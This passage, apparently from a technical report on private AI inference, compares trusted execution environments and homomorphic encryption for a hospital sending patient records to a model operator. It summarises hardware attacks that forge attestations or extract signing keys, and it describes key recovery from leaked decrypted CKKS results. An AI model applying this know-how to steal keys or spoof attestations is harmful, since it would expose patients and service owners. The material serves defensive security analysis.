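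An integrity check alone does not prevent this. Intel (2025) lists the inputs to TDX's optional integrity code as the ciphertext, a value that depends on the address, some ownership information and a secret key. The list does not include a counter, so if an attacker restores an old ciphertext together with its old code, the two still match.

A dictionary of ciphertexts can also expose cryptographic keys. Signing software typically works through a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching a value from a small table for each group of bits. If every value in the table has a recognisable ciphertext, the sequence of ciphertexts reveals the secret number. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the values it fetches still differ. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from constant-time code running in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Those processors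 can hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but a device on the memory bus can still read them.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

Researchers published three such attacks in the autumn of 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. A passive interposer only reads memory traffic, while an active one also interferes with it.

| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Result |
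|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025), passive | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A device on the memory bus | An SGX attestation key in about 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM (2025), active | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Reading and writing protected memory on SGX, back doors in virtual machines on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (October 2025), passive | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A device on the memory bus and control of the operating system | Intel keys that certify attestations, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
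| DDRop (September 2026), active | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 | One brief visit, plus control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware | On TDX, reading protected memory and forging attestations |

The WireTap figures come from Particle.news' *WireTap Attack Steals Intel SGX Attestation Keys via DDR4 Interposer*. The Georgia Tech and Purdue University team behind WireTap went on to build TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM. According to The Hacker News, their interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes Intel's and AMD's startup checks, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

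For a short time, customers with newer servers could regard these attacks as a problem of old hardware. On 22 October 2025, Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, wrote that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 or to TDX. TEE.fail became public six days later. It took its key from a fully updated Intel server, so prompt patching would not have helped.

DDRop was the first active attack to work on DDR5. Its interposer makes the memory module discard chosen writes without the processor detecting it, so the old contents remain. On TDX, trusted firmware clears the table that determines which memory a confidential virtual machine may use. If the interposer drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left there beforehand, and the attacker's own virtual machine can reach any part of memory.

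How much the attacker can then do depends on which TDX mode is in use. The default mode, logical integrity, relies on access rules, and the optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds the integrity code. Two of the DDRop results held only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026): reading a victim's memory and switching a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy out its contents. De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge an attestation in cryptographic mode. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with a legitimate program's, and the processor signed the false record.

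The stronger mode therefore helps the hospital less than it appears to. An operator could no longer use DDRop to read the virtual machine already handling the hospital's prompts. But the operator could start a rogue virtual machine with the measurement M* that the hospital expects, and the hospital would send its next prompt there.

Before these attacks, people who ran TEE-based services often argued that tapping a memory bus required a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around $170,000, from a 2020 paper whose authors include Popa. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000, and the parts for DDRop cost about a thousandth of the estimate. The DDRop figure leaves out assembly and the researchers' development work, which was surely the larger expense, but the team has published its designs, so later attackers don't have to repeat that work.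 At these prices the equipment no longer deters anyone, and protection depends on who can get near the machine.

### What one stolen key is worth

Stealing an attestation key through an interposer can harm more people than the customers of the server it is attached to. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that Intel certifies for each machine, which is used to certify the machine's attestation keys. With it they could create their own attestation keys and sign any statement they liked, on any computer.

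The hospital's check would accept such a statement, just as it would accept one from a corrupt insider at the vendor. Even the firmware version would be recent, because the key came from a fully patched machine. The forger can do this without an insider by buying one server.

The condition behind the guarantee is therefore much stronger than it first appears. Let C be the set of all chips that the vendor has certified and not revoked. A client that accepts an attestation from any genuine chip relies on the statement

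for every chip i in C, the secret key of i is still secret.

Good security at the hospital's own provider does not help the hospital, because the forger can take a key from a different machine. Keysight calls this a "Break Once, Run Everywhere" attack. Every SGX machine has its own key, so a leak compromises only one identity, but a client cannot tell that a signature came from a compromised key. The vendor can revoke the key only after someone discovers the theft.

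The same trick works on AI services that use NVIDIA's GPUs. The confidential virtual machine is supposed to check that the GPU's attestation comes from the GPU it is using. If the virtual machine's own attestation is forged, that check can't be relied on. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, by presenting a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. The hospital's prompt would be readable on such a machine, even though nobody had broken the GPU.

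Attackers can also steal keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attackers ran their own code on the chip's security co-processor and extracted the secret seed for the key that signs its attestations. The interposer attacks are still harder to deal with, because the vendors do not intend to fix them.

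### The vendors' position

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail on the day it became public. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. NVIDIA also treats physical attacks as out of scope, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

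*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vendors do intend memory encryption to stop some physical attacks, such as reading a memory module after someone has removed it from the server. But their threat models exclude an attacker who attaches a device to the bus of a running machine.

The vendors' security claims can be written as "property P holds against adversary A, provided that S is true". The vendors exclude anyone with an interposer from A, so S has to include the condition that nobody tampers with the board. An ordinary attestation contains no evidence that this condition holds, because it identifies the code and the chip but not the building the machine is in.

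The security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the exclusion, writing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against. A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied under the post that a processor can hardly protect a whole system from every physical threat. He thinks that would require the tamper protection of hardware security modules, specialised devices for guarding keys.

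Stubbs is right about what a processor can do, and the vendors did publish the limits of their products. But Schneier's complaint is fair where sellers promise protection from the cloud provider without qualification. A cloud provider employs people who administer servers remotely and people who work on them in person, and the protection works only against the first group.

### How well guarded doors answer the problem

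The defence of the vendors' position is that servers with TEEs stand in guarded data centres, where nobody can attach anything to them. The strength of this defence depends on whose data centre it is.

**A large cloud.** Here the defence is at its best. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would be irrational to attack its own servers. Put as an inequality, the provider has no reason to attack if

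G < p × L,

where G is what it would gain from the stolen data, p is the probability of exposure and L is the loss of reputation and future revenue. For a company whose business is renting out servers, L is enormous. The weak point is p. The DDRop attack on a victim's virtual machine leaves its attestation status unchanged, so the customer sees nothing, and exposure would have to come from an inspection or from an employee who talks.

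The inequality looks different for a single technician, who has much less to lose than the company and might accept a bribe. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors among the people who could install an interposer. The attack also needs control of the server's software, so a corrupt technician would need an accomplice in a cloud that gives hardware and software work to different people. A hospital can reasonably accept the remaining risk, but the owner of very valuable weights has more reason to worry, because G might be large enough to justify bribing two people.

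**A small anonymous host.** The defence fails completely here because the operator is the person with physical access. Many blockchain networks are permissionless, meaning anyone can contribute a machine from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation. An anonymous operator has no reputation to lose, so L is close to zero.

Chuang and colleagues attacked several such systems. In BuilderNet, a service for the Ethereum blockchain that handles millions of dollars a month, they showed that a malicious operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Secret Network, which runs private contracts, shares one master key among all its validating machines. The researchers extracted the key from a single machine, which broke the confidentiality of the entire network. The resellers of AI models that Zhang and colleagues audited are in a similar position. Most of them have no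 verifiable identity, so attestation from one of them would be very weak evidence of good conduct.

Guards keep intruders away from a server, but they let in officials with a court order to seize it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access as one way to install an interposer. The provider's reputation offers little protection here, because customers are unlikely to blame a company for obeying the law.

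Memory encryption works well if the officials unplug the machine, because the temporary key that encrypted the hospital's virtual machine is then gone and the memory is useless to them. If the machine stays on and they take control of its software, an interposer might expose everything that passes through it. Even an unplugged machine still holds the fused secrets behind its attestation keys. With TEE.fail, the officials could restart it in a laboratory, extract the key that Intel certified, and impersonate the server to anyone who still accepts that key.

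Guards protect a board only after it arrives, so someone could plant an interposer or swap in an altered memory module while the server is in transit. The attacker would normally also need to control the server's software later, which limits the danger. Stealing the key before delivery removes that need. Anyone who has the machine at that stage controls both its hardware and its software, and can take the key and send the server on with no trace of tampering. Sakurai suggests that the new owner reset the machine's identity on arrival, which Intel's chips allow, but the hospital has to trust that the provider did so.

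### Repairing the encryption

TDX's cryptographic integrity mode is available today on some processors. A random change to memory has about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the mode's 28-bit code. The codes are stored in the part of memory that normally holds error-correcting data. According to Intel, this uses no extra memory bandwidth but leaves less room for error correction, so the memory becomes less reliable. That is a significant drawback for a provider with a very large number of modules, which may be why the mode is optional. The mode blocks the two DDRop results that depend on the default mode, but it does not stop the forged measurement or an observer who compares ciphertexts.

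Restoring the counter would solve both problems, because ciphertexts would stop repeating and old ones would stop working. It would require the storage and extra reads described above. For a model on a GPU, this would mainly slow work on the CPU, because the weights are in the GPU's own memory.

Existing servers will not get this repair. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine, and the researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Battering RAM also argues that a real defence requires a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

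A press report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post describes a software stopgap that puts a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data before encryption, so that ciphertexts no longer repeat. This doubles the memory the data takes up, and the processor still accepts an old block that an attacker has restored.

### Proving where a machine stands

Since the hardware will stay vulnerable for years, several groups want to give clients evidence of who keeps the machine. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier, and the attestation or its certificates contain it. A provider can publish a signed list L of the identifiers of its own machines, and the client adds one condition to its check:

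accept ⇔ all earlier checks pass ∧ chip identifier ∈ L.

This addresses the worst consequence of a stolen key. The vendor's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a key from a second-hand server carries an identifier that is not on the list. The client now depends only on the secrecy of the keys of the machines in L, rather than of every key in C. An attacker also can't combine the provider's published certificate with an attestation from another machine, because the two identifiers would differ.

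Flashbots, a company that develops TEE-based systems for Ethereum, already uses a version of this from Google. A client looks up the identifier in Google's public registry to find out whether a TDX machine belongs to Google. Sakurai compares most of the other proposals:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's provenance check | Google | One online lookup; only TDX machines in Google's cloud |
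| AMD's VLEK | Cloud providers registered with AMD | Only SEV-SNP; apparently closed to other owners |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The machine's owner | Only SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | About 5 milliseconds added to each check |
| Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip | 300 to 550 milliseconds for the chip's signature |
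| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks of each machine, such as visits by members |

The times are short compared with the several seconds that a language model may need for a long record, and a client can check once and then send many prompts. The organisational burden is greater. The Proof of Cloud Alliance has the most demanding procedure, since its members do not have to rely on the provider's claims, but it is slow. In December 2025, the member zkVerify (2025) wrote that a sixth machine would follow in the coming weeks.

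DCEA uses a TPM, a security chip that records which software a server started and signs the record. When a customer rents a whole machine, this lets the client check the hypervisor too, and an outsider can't pass off a different machine by relaying its signatures. Rezabek and colleagues point out that if the TPM fails, the client still has the ordinary TEE guarantee. In an ordinary cloud, however, the provider runs a virtual TPM in software and issues its certificate, so the evidence is only as trustworthy as the provider's own operations. Sakurai objects that a TPM also adds weaknesses of its own.

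All these schemes certify a machine at one moment, but it can be moved afterwards. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a dishonest data centre that removes an endorsed server. The server still passes the check from its new location until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, give Intel's endorsements a default lifetime of five years and no built-in way to be revoked early, although they advise owners to choose shorter periods. TEE Anchor includes a revocation list, which works if the owner notices that the server is gone and is willing to report it.

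The hospital adopted a TEE to avoid trusting the operator, but relying on proof of location also means trusting the operator to keep people with interposers away from the board. That is still much less than trusting the operator with everything, because a remote administrator cannot attach a device. Knowing that prompts go to a large provider's building helps a hospital a good deal if it fears careless staff or outside hackers, but it helps a model's owner who fears the provider itself very little, since the provider signs the list.

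## Homomorphic encryption: trusting a hard problem instead of a machine

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital can send a prompt to an operator it does not trust to keep secrets. The server never holds the decryption key, so a dishonest administrator, an interposer on the memory bus or a corrupt maker of the server's chips would find only ciphertexts. The secrecy of the prompt depends mainly on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called learning with errors. The computation runs thousands of times slower than it would on unencrypted data.

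### A toy encryption with small numbers

Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations that are all slightly wrong. Regev introduced it in 2005, according to *NoMod* (2025), a study of attacks on LWE.

Suppose the hospital's secret key is a pair of numbers, s = (4, 7), and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, so that 1,630 becomes 630. To encrypt a message m between 0 and 9, the hospital picks two random numbers a₁ and a₂ and a small random error e, and computes

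b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + e + 100m (mod 1000).

The ciphertext is (a₁, a₂, b). To decrypt it, the hospital subtracts a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ from b and rounds to the nearest hundred.

| | a₁ | a₂ | Error | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of 2 | 31 | 58 | 3 | 733 |
| Ciphertext of 5 | 72 | 15 | 4 | 897 |
| Their sum | 103 | 73 | 7 | 630 |

The server can add the ciphertexts column by column without seeing the key or the errors. The hospital then computes 4 × 103 + 7 × 73 = 923 and subtracts this from 630. The result is −293, which wraps around to 707. The nearest hundred is 700, so the answer is 7. The remainder, also 7, is the sum of the two errors.

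The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows, such as one of the model's weights. Multiplying the ciphertext of 2 by 4 gives (124, 232, 932), which decrypts to 812, the right answer of 8 with an error of 12. Once the error passes 50, rounding gives a wrong answer. If every fresh error is at most 4, the hospital can rely on a sum of 12 ciphertexts, whose error is at most 48, but not of 13.

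The errors are inconvenient, but the scheme would be insecure without them. Anyone who knew the messages in two error-free ciphertexts would have two exact equations for the two unknown parts of the key, and could solve for it. With errors in the equations, the usual method of elimination fails because multiplying and adding the equations makes the errors grow until they obscure the answer.

The toy key is still easy to find because there are only a million candidates, but real keys have tens of thousands of coefficients. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for studying attacks on LWE, notes that for certain parameters, no known classical or quantum algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time.

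### From the toy to CKKS

Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It replaces the toy's lists of numbers with polynomials, typically with N = 65,536 coefficients. Its security rests on the polynomial version of the problem, ring learning with errors (ring-LWE). One ciphertext holds up to N/2 = 32,768 numbers in separate slots, and an addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once.

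CKKS stores decimals as scaled whole numbers. With a scale of 100, 1.23 becomes 123 and 2.50 becomes 250. Their product, 30,750, has a scale of 10,000, so the server divides by 100 and gets about 308, which stands for 3.08 instead of the exact 3.075. CKKS treats the error that encryption adds as one more rounding error and leaves it in the decrypted result. Neural networks tolerate small rounding errors, so CKKS suits them well.

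Each of these divisions also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, the number at which its arithmetic wraps around. Cryptographers measure the remaining modulus in levels. Each multiplication uses up one level, and a ciphertext with none left cannot be multiplied again.

The server cannot pick out a single slot, but it can shift all of them by k places. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, which describes a system called Themis, give the standard way to multiply a matrix A by an encrypted vector x using only shifts:

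Ax = Σₖ Dₖ(A) ⊙ ρᵏ(x).

Here Dₖ(A) is the k-th diagonal of the matrix A, ρᵏ shifts the vector by k places, and ⊙ multiplies slot by slot. If A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and x = (5, 6), the diagonals are (1, 4) and (2, 3). The sum is (1, 4) ⊙ (5, 6) + (2, 3) ⊙ (6, 5) = (17, 39), the same result as ordinary matrix multiplication.

The weights have to become polynomials too, which takes a lot of space. This expanded one 8-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to 112 terabytes. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system for encrypted inference on several GPUs, reduced that to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repeated patterns in the encoded weights.

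### Why softmax has to become a polynomial

With only addition and multiplication available, the server can compute nothing but polynomials. A language model also needs softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

This requires exponentials and a division. The activation function in Llama models, SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x)), does too, and the layers that normalise intermediate values need an inverse square root. The server evaluates a polynomial approximation of each function.

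Such an approximation is good only on a chosen interval and can go badly wrong outside it. For an interval of half-width h and a permitted error τ, Fan and colleagues give a degree that is sufficient:

d ≥ h (C/τ)^(1/r),

where C and r depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the interval doubles this degree, and a higher degree takes more multiplications. Language models make matters worse because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. Designers therefore transform the weights in advance to spread those outliers over many coordinates.

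Themis keeps the interval for softmax small with the identity

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ².

The server divides the scores by 2ᵏ, approximates softmax on these smaller numbers, and applies the identity k times to get the softmax of the original scores. Most layers need two rounds, and the last needs five.

The approximations have had little effect on accuracy in tests so far. Replacing the functions with polynomials raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79 in an unencrypted run on only 1,016 tokens. In a separate encrypted test, the model predicted the expected next token in all three repetitions.

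Fan and colleagues chose their intervals by running the model on general text and adding a 20% margin. A medical record full of abbreviations and laboratory values might still push a number outside its interval, and the server would not detect this because it processes only ciphertexts. Jayashankar and colleagues list robustness to unusual inputs as future work.

### Why bootstrapping costs so much

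A sufficiently accurate softmax needs at least 20 levels, according to *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an encrypted system for BERT-base, a small model that classifies text. Practical ciphertexts often have fewer. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system, AR-HE, with 13 usable levels. The server therefore has to refresh its ciphertexts repeatedly through bootstrapping. To bootstrap a ciphertext, the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and obtains a new ciphertext of the same value with its levels restored.

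Starting with more levels would require a larger modulus, which makes ring-LWE easier to solve if N stays the same. For N = 65,536, Jayashankar and colleagues keep the total modulus below 1,782 bits to reach 128-bit security, which means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. AR-HE's modulus has 1,465 bits. Bootstrapping uses 714 of them, more than the 598 used by the 13 levels available to the model.

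One bootstrap in AR-HE takes 368.4 milliseconds on an H100, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. Generating one token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, takes 544 seconds, of which 395 are spent on 1,072 bootstraps. Bootstrapping also takes up about 74% of the time in MOAI, and 59% in the system that *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes for generating text with a key-value cache.

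Bootstrapping is not always the slowest step, though. In a typical layer of Themis, it takes 2.3 of 11.1 seconds, and multiplications by the weights take more than twice as long, so faster bootstrapping alone would not make Themis fast.

### What the secrecy of the prompt depends on

The guarantee is that the server's operator learns nothing about the prompt or the answer except their lengths, provided that:

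1. Ring-LWE is hard at the chosen parameters. For AR-HE, a standard estimation tool puts the cheapest known attack at 2^140.8 operations. The estimate covers only attacks that someone has already invented, and Kanpak and Unat claim security only against classical computers.
2. The scheme has circular security. The server needs evaluation keys, which are encryptions of functions of the secret key under that same key. Publishing them has to be safe, and nobody has proved that this follows from the hardness of ring-LWE.
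3. The server is honest-but-curious, as all five systems described here assume.
4. The hospital's software is sound and keeps the key secret. If a faulty random number generator made the errors predictable, an attacker could subtract them and solve the equations exactly.
5. The hospital never lets the server see decrypted approximate results.

The third assumption matters less for secrecy than it seems to. A server that departs from the protocol still has only ciphertexts and public keys, and it can't learn the data by computing on them unless it can break the encryption. It could learn something by tampering with an answer and watching how the hospital reacts, which falls under the fifth assumption.

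Key handling is easy to get wrong when moving from research to practice. The program Kanpak and Unat used for their measurements holds the secret key in the same process as the server's code so that they can check intermediate results. That is sensible in an experiment, but a deployment would have to keep the key completely separate from the server's code.

### How a decrypted result can expose the key

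When the hospital decrypts the toy ciphertexts of 2 and 5, it gets 203 and 504 before rounding. Rounding removes the errors, but CKKS keeps them. Suppose the hospital sends the unrounded numbers back to the server, perhaps in a bug report. The server subtracts them from the values of b, which it already has, and obtains

31s₁ + 58s₂ = 530 (mod 1000)
72s₁ + 15s₂ = 393 (mod 1000).

These equations contain no errors, and their only solution is the secret key, s = (4, 7). That key decrypts every other ciphertext that the hospital encrypted with it. In CKKS, a single ciphertext contains equations for the whole key. Li and Micciancio published this attack in 2021.

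A hospital could avoid sending back raw numbers, but it might still reveal something by resending a prompt after a garbled answer. Kanpak and Unat's security proof does not cover actions that depend on a decrypted value and are visible to the server. It therefore does not cover a doctor who reads the summary and asks a follow-up question, even if the server can see only that a question was sent and when. This is a gap in the proof rather than a known attack, since a follow-up question reveals much less than a list of decrypted numbers.

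The usual fix, noise flooding, adds a much larger random error to a result before its release. Choosing how much to add requires a reliable bound on the existing error, which Kanpak and Unat have not measured.

### Wrong answers and readable weights

Homomorphic encryption alone doesn't let the hospital check the answer. The operator could write a false summary and encrypt it with the hospital's public key, and it would decrypt normally. Zero-knowledge proofs could make the answer checkable, but they would require more computation.

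The weights also stay readable on the server, which is acceptable if the model's owner runs the server but not if the owner rents machines from a cloud provider. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public.

In Themis, the hospital also receives part of the model. The client needs the table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, to look up the prompt's tokens before encrypting the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, this table has 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers, about 525 million of the model's 8 billion parameters. An owner who wants to keep every weight secret would need a different design.

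### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 measured

The published times are hard to compare, because some cover only the prefill and others a generated token.

| System | Model | Hardware | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | Eight B200 GPUs | Prefill of 128 tokens | 43 s |
| Cerium | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Prefill of 128 tokens | 370 s |
| Themis | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Prefill of 128 tokens, server only | 366.4 s |
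| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | One generated token, added up from timings of parts | 97 s |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small, random weights | One H100 | One generated token, client offline | 544 s |
| AR-HE | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Bootstrapping for one generated token, projected | 0.44 hours |
| MOAI | BERT-base | One H200 | One input of 128 tokens, averaged over 256 | 2.36 min |

Cerium and Themis took almost the same time on one H100, which suggests that about six minutes is a fair figure for current software. However, Themis's parameters appear to give less than 128-bit security. Its 37 levels use moduli of 59 or 60 bits each, about 2,200 bits in total, while Cerium stays below 1,782 bits with the same polynomial degree N. A safer version of Themis would need either a smaller total modulus, which would require more bootstraps, or larger polynomials.

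MOAI's figure of 2.36 minutes per input is an average over a batch of 256 that took about ten hours. The system packs all 256 inputs into the same ciphertexts, which helps a hospital with a large backlog but not one waiting for a single result.

The systems also differ in what the client has to do. In Cachemir, the tokens come from outside the encrypted computation, so at every step a client would have to decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted. AR-HE chooses each token under encryption. The server computes a vector with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else, without seeing where the 1 is, and multiplies it by the table of embeddings to get the next input. Because the server cannot see whether the answer is finished, the client has to fix the number of tokens in advance.

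Keeping the client offline adds little to the server's computing time. Kanpak and Unat estimate that involving the client at every step would save only 2.2% of the server's time on GPT-2 small, and the client would have to stay online for 4.72 hours to receive 16 tokens. But the token AR-HE selects under encryption sometimes differs from the one the ordinary model selects. In tests on nanoGPT, a smaller model, all 24 tokens matched for one prompt, but only 5 of 8 matched for another.

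The projection of 0.44 hours (26 minutes) for Llama-3-8B is also not a lower limit. It multiplies 4,260 bootstraps by 368.4 milliseconds, while Cerium performs a bootstrap in 19.5 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. Cerium's figure can't simply be substituted into AR-HE's projection, because it comes from a separate benchmark and the two systems use different parameters. Still, much of the gap between AR-HE's 26 minutes and Cachemir's 97 seconds probably comes from software and packing.

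None of these tests resembles the hospital's request. The work grows at least in proportion to the length of the record, so at Themis's speed, a record of 8,000 tokens would take at least 62.5 × 366.4 seconds, or more than six hours. A summary of 128 tokens at Cachemir's speed would add three and a half hours. A hospital could start the job the evening before an appointment, but could not run it during the appointment.

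Jayashankar and colleagues propose predicting disease or genetic risk as a more suitable task for a hospital. A model for this task produces its result in one pass instead of generating text token by token, and a doctor can wait a minute for it. The server can also save time if part of the prompt is public. Fan and colleagues report that another system handled a 4,096-token prompt in 85 seconds on eight GPUs by encrypting only the last 128 tokens. This does not help with a medical record, because all of it is private.

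### How much slower than ordinary inference

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For the prompt that Themis processed, this comes to

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 128 ≈ 2.05 × 10¹² operations.

Assume that an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its rated peak. The unencrypted prefill then takes about 0.005 seconds, and the slowdown is

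366.4 / 0.005 ≈ 70,000.

Jayashankar and colleagues measured the unencrypted prefill at 0.03 seconds on an H100, which implies a slowdown by a factor of about 12,000. The figures differ because a 128-token prompt is too short to use the GPU fully. The higher figure is probably the better guide for the hospital's much longer records.

*Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models* (Trivedi, 2026) puts the overhead for a small model at roughly five orders of magnitude. That fits the results from THOR, an earlier system that took 602 seconds to process a BERT-base input. The same type of GPU takes 0.009 seconds without encryption, so the overhead was a factor of about 67,000. Cerium takes 66 seconds on that type of GPU, so better software has cut the factor to about 7,000.

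Using more GPUs shortens the wait but does not reduce the total GPU time. Cerium's prefill uses 344 seconds of GPU time on eight B200s, compared with 241 on one. Batching also saves less than it does for unencrypted requests, because encrypted requests from different customers use different keys and cannot share a ciphertext. The difference in cost is therefore larger than these ratios.

### If the problem falls in ten years

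An operator can keep every ciphertext it receives. With AR-HE's parameters, a ciphertext takes up about 11 megabytes and holds four tokens for Llama-3-8B. A record of 8,000 tokens would take up about 21 gigabytes, which is cheap to store for decades.

Suppose the hospital sends the record in 2026 and someone finds a practical way to solve ring-LWE in 2036. The operator could then recover the key from the public material it has kept and read the whole record. Nothing the hospital did after 2026 would help, because a new key or a better scheme protects only new prompts. If a record has to stay secret for L years after the hospital sends it in year t, the hardness assumption is really that

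nobody can solve the problem at these parameters before year t + L.

Genetic data can remain sensitive for a patient's whole life and also concerns relatives, so L might be 50 years or more. Even a small yearly risk adds up over that time. If the chance of a break were 1% a year, the assumption would hold for 50 years with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate.

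A TEE has a narrower version of this problem. Its memory key is temporary, so an operator who wants the prompt usually has to attack the chip while the prompt is on it. An eavesdropper could still record the encrypted connection to the TEE and decrypt it later if the key exchange is broken. The hospital can protect that connection with two kinds of cryptography, so that an attacker has to break both. A second layer can't protect the prompt from a homomorphic server in the same way, because the server would have to remove any outer layer before it could compute on the ciphertext inside.

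### Attacks on lattice schemes in 2026

Ring-LWE belongs to lattice cryptography, whose security depends on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers made unusual progress against lattice schemes in 2026, some of it with AI.

*Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview on code-breaking tasks in July. The model found new weaknesses in HAWK, an experimental lattice signature scheme, and in a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the team had wanted to explore a completely new direction in lattice cryptography (Leiden University, 2026). CKKS relies on ring-LWE and HAWK relies on a different problem, so the attack on HAWK does not carry over to CKKS.

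The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, used AI to attack a newly published homomorphic encryption scheme based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The scheme was not CKKS, but the attack suggests that new schemes will face many more capable attackers than they used to, which is a reason to prefer schemes that have survived years of study.

Other researchers train machine-learning models to recover LWE keys directly. These attacks work best on sparse keys, in which most coefficients are zero (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026, *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*). CKKS systems often use sparse keys because they reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. AR-HE's key has only 192 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536. But the attacks have succeeded only on much smaller problems. *NoMod*, for example,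 recovered keys with 350 coefficients, each 0 or 1. That is far fewer than 65,536, although the comparison is incomplete because a large modulus makes CKKS easier to attack than its dimension alone implies.

The result closest to CKKS came in November. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of ring-LWE in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Rumours that AI had cracked encryption soon spread on social media, as Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* recounts.

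No one can use the algorithm to read the hospital's prompts today. It needs a large quantum computer, and against NIST's lattice standards it requires vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Anthropic found no better classical attack on mainstream lattice schemes and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic structure that ring-LWE gets from its polynomials. Some of Anthropic's results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

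For stored ciphertexts, future improvements to the attack matter as much as the resources it requires today, and CIRG considers it reasonable to expect such improvements in the near future. CIRG's comparison of the resources required covers the NIST standards, whose keys have at most a few thousand coefficients. CKKS uses much larger polynomials and moduli, so the comparison does not show how the attack would perform against it.

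A hospital that wants a safety margin would normally choose larger polynomials and accept a slower computation. Anthropic's result makes this less effective against quantum attacks, because it implies that security grows much more slowly with size than cryptographers had believed, for at least some ways of scaling up. Moving to unstructured lattices would avoid the attack but give up much of the efficiency of CKKS, which is already too slow for the hospital's summaries.

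## Secure multiparty computation: trusting that the parties do not collude

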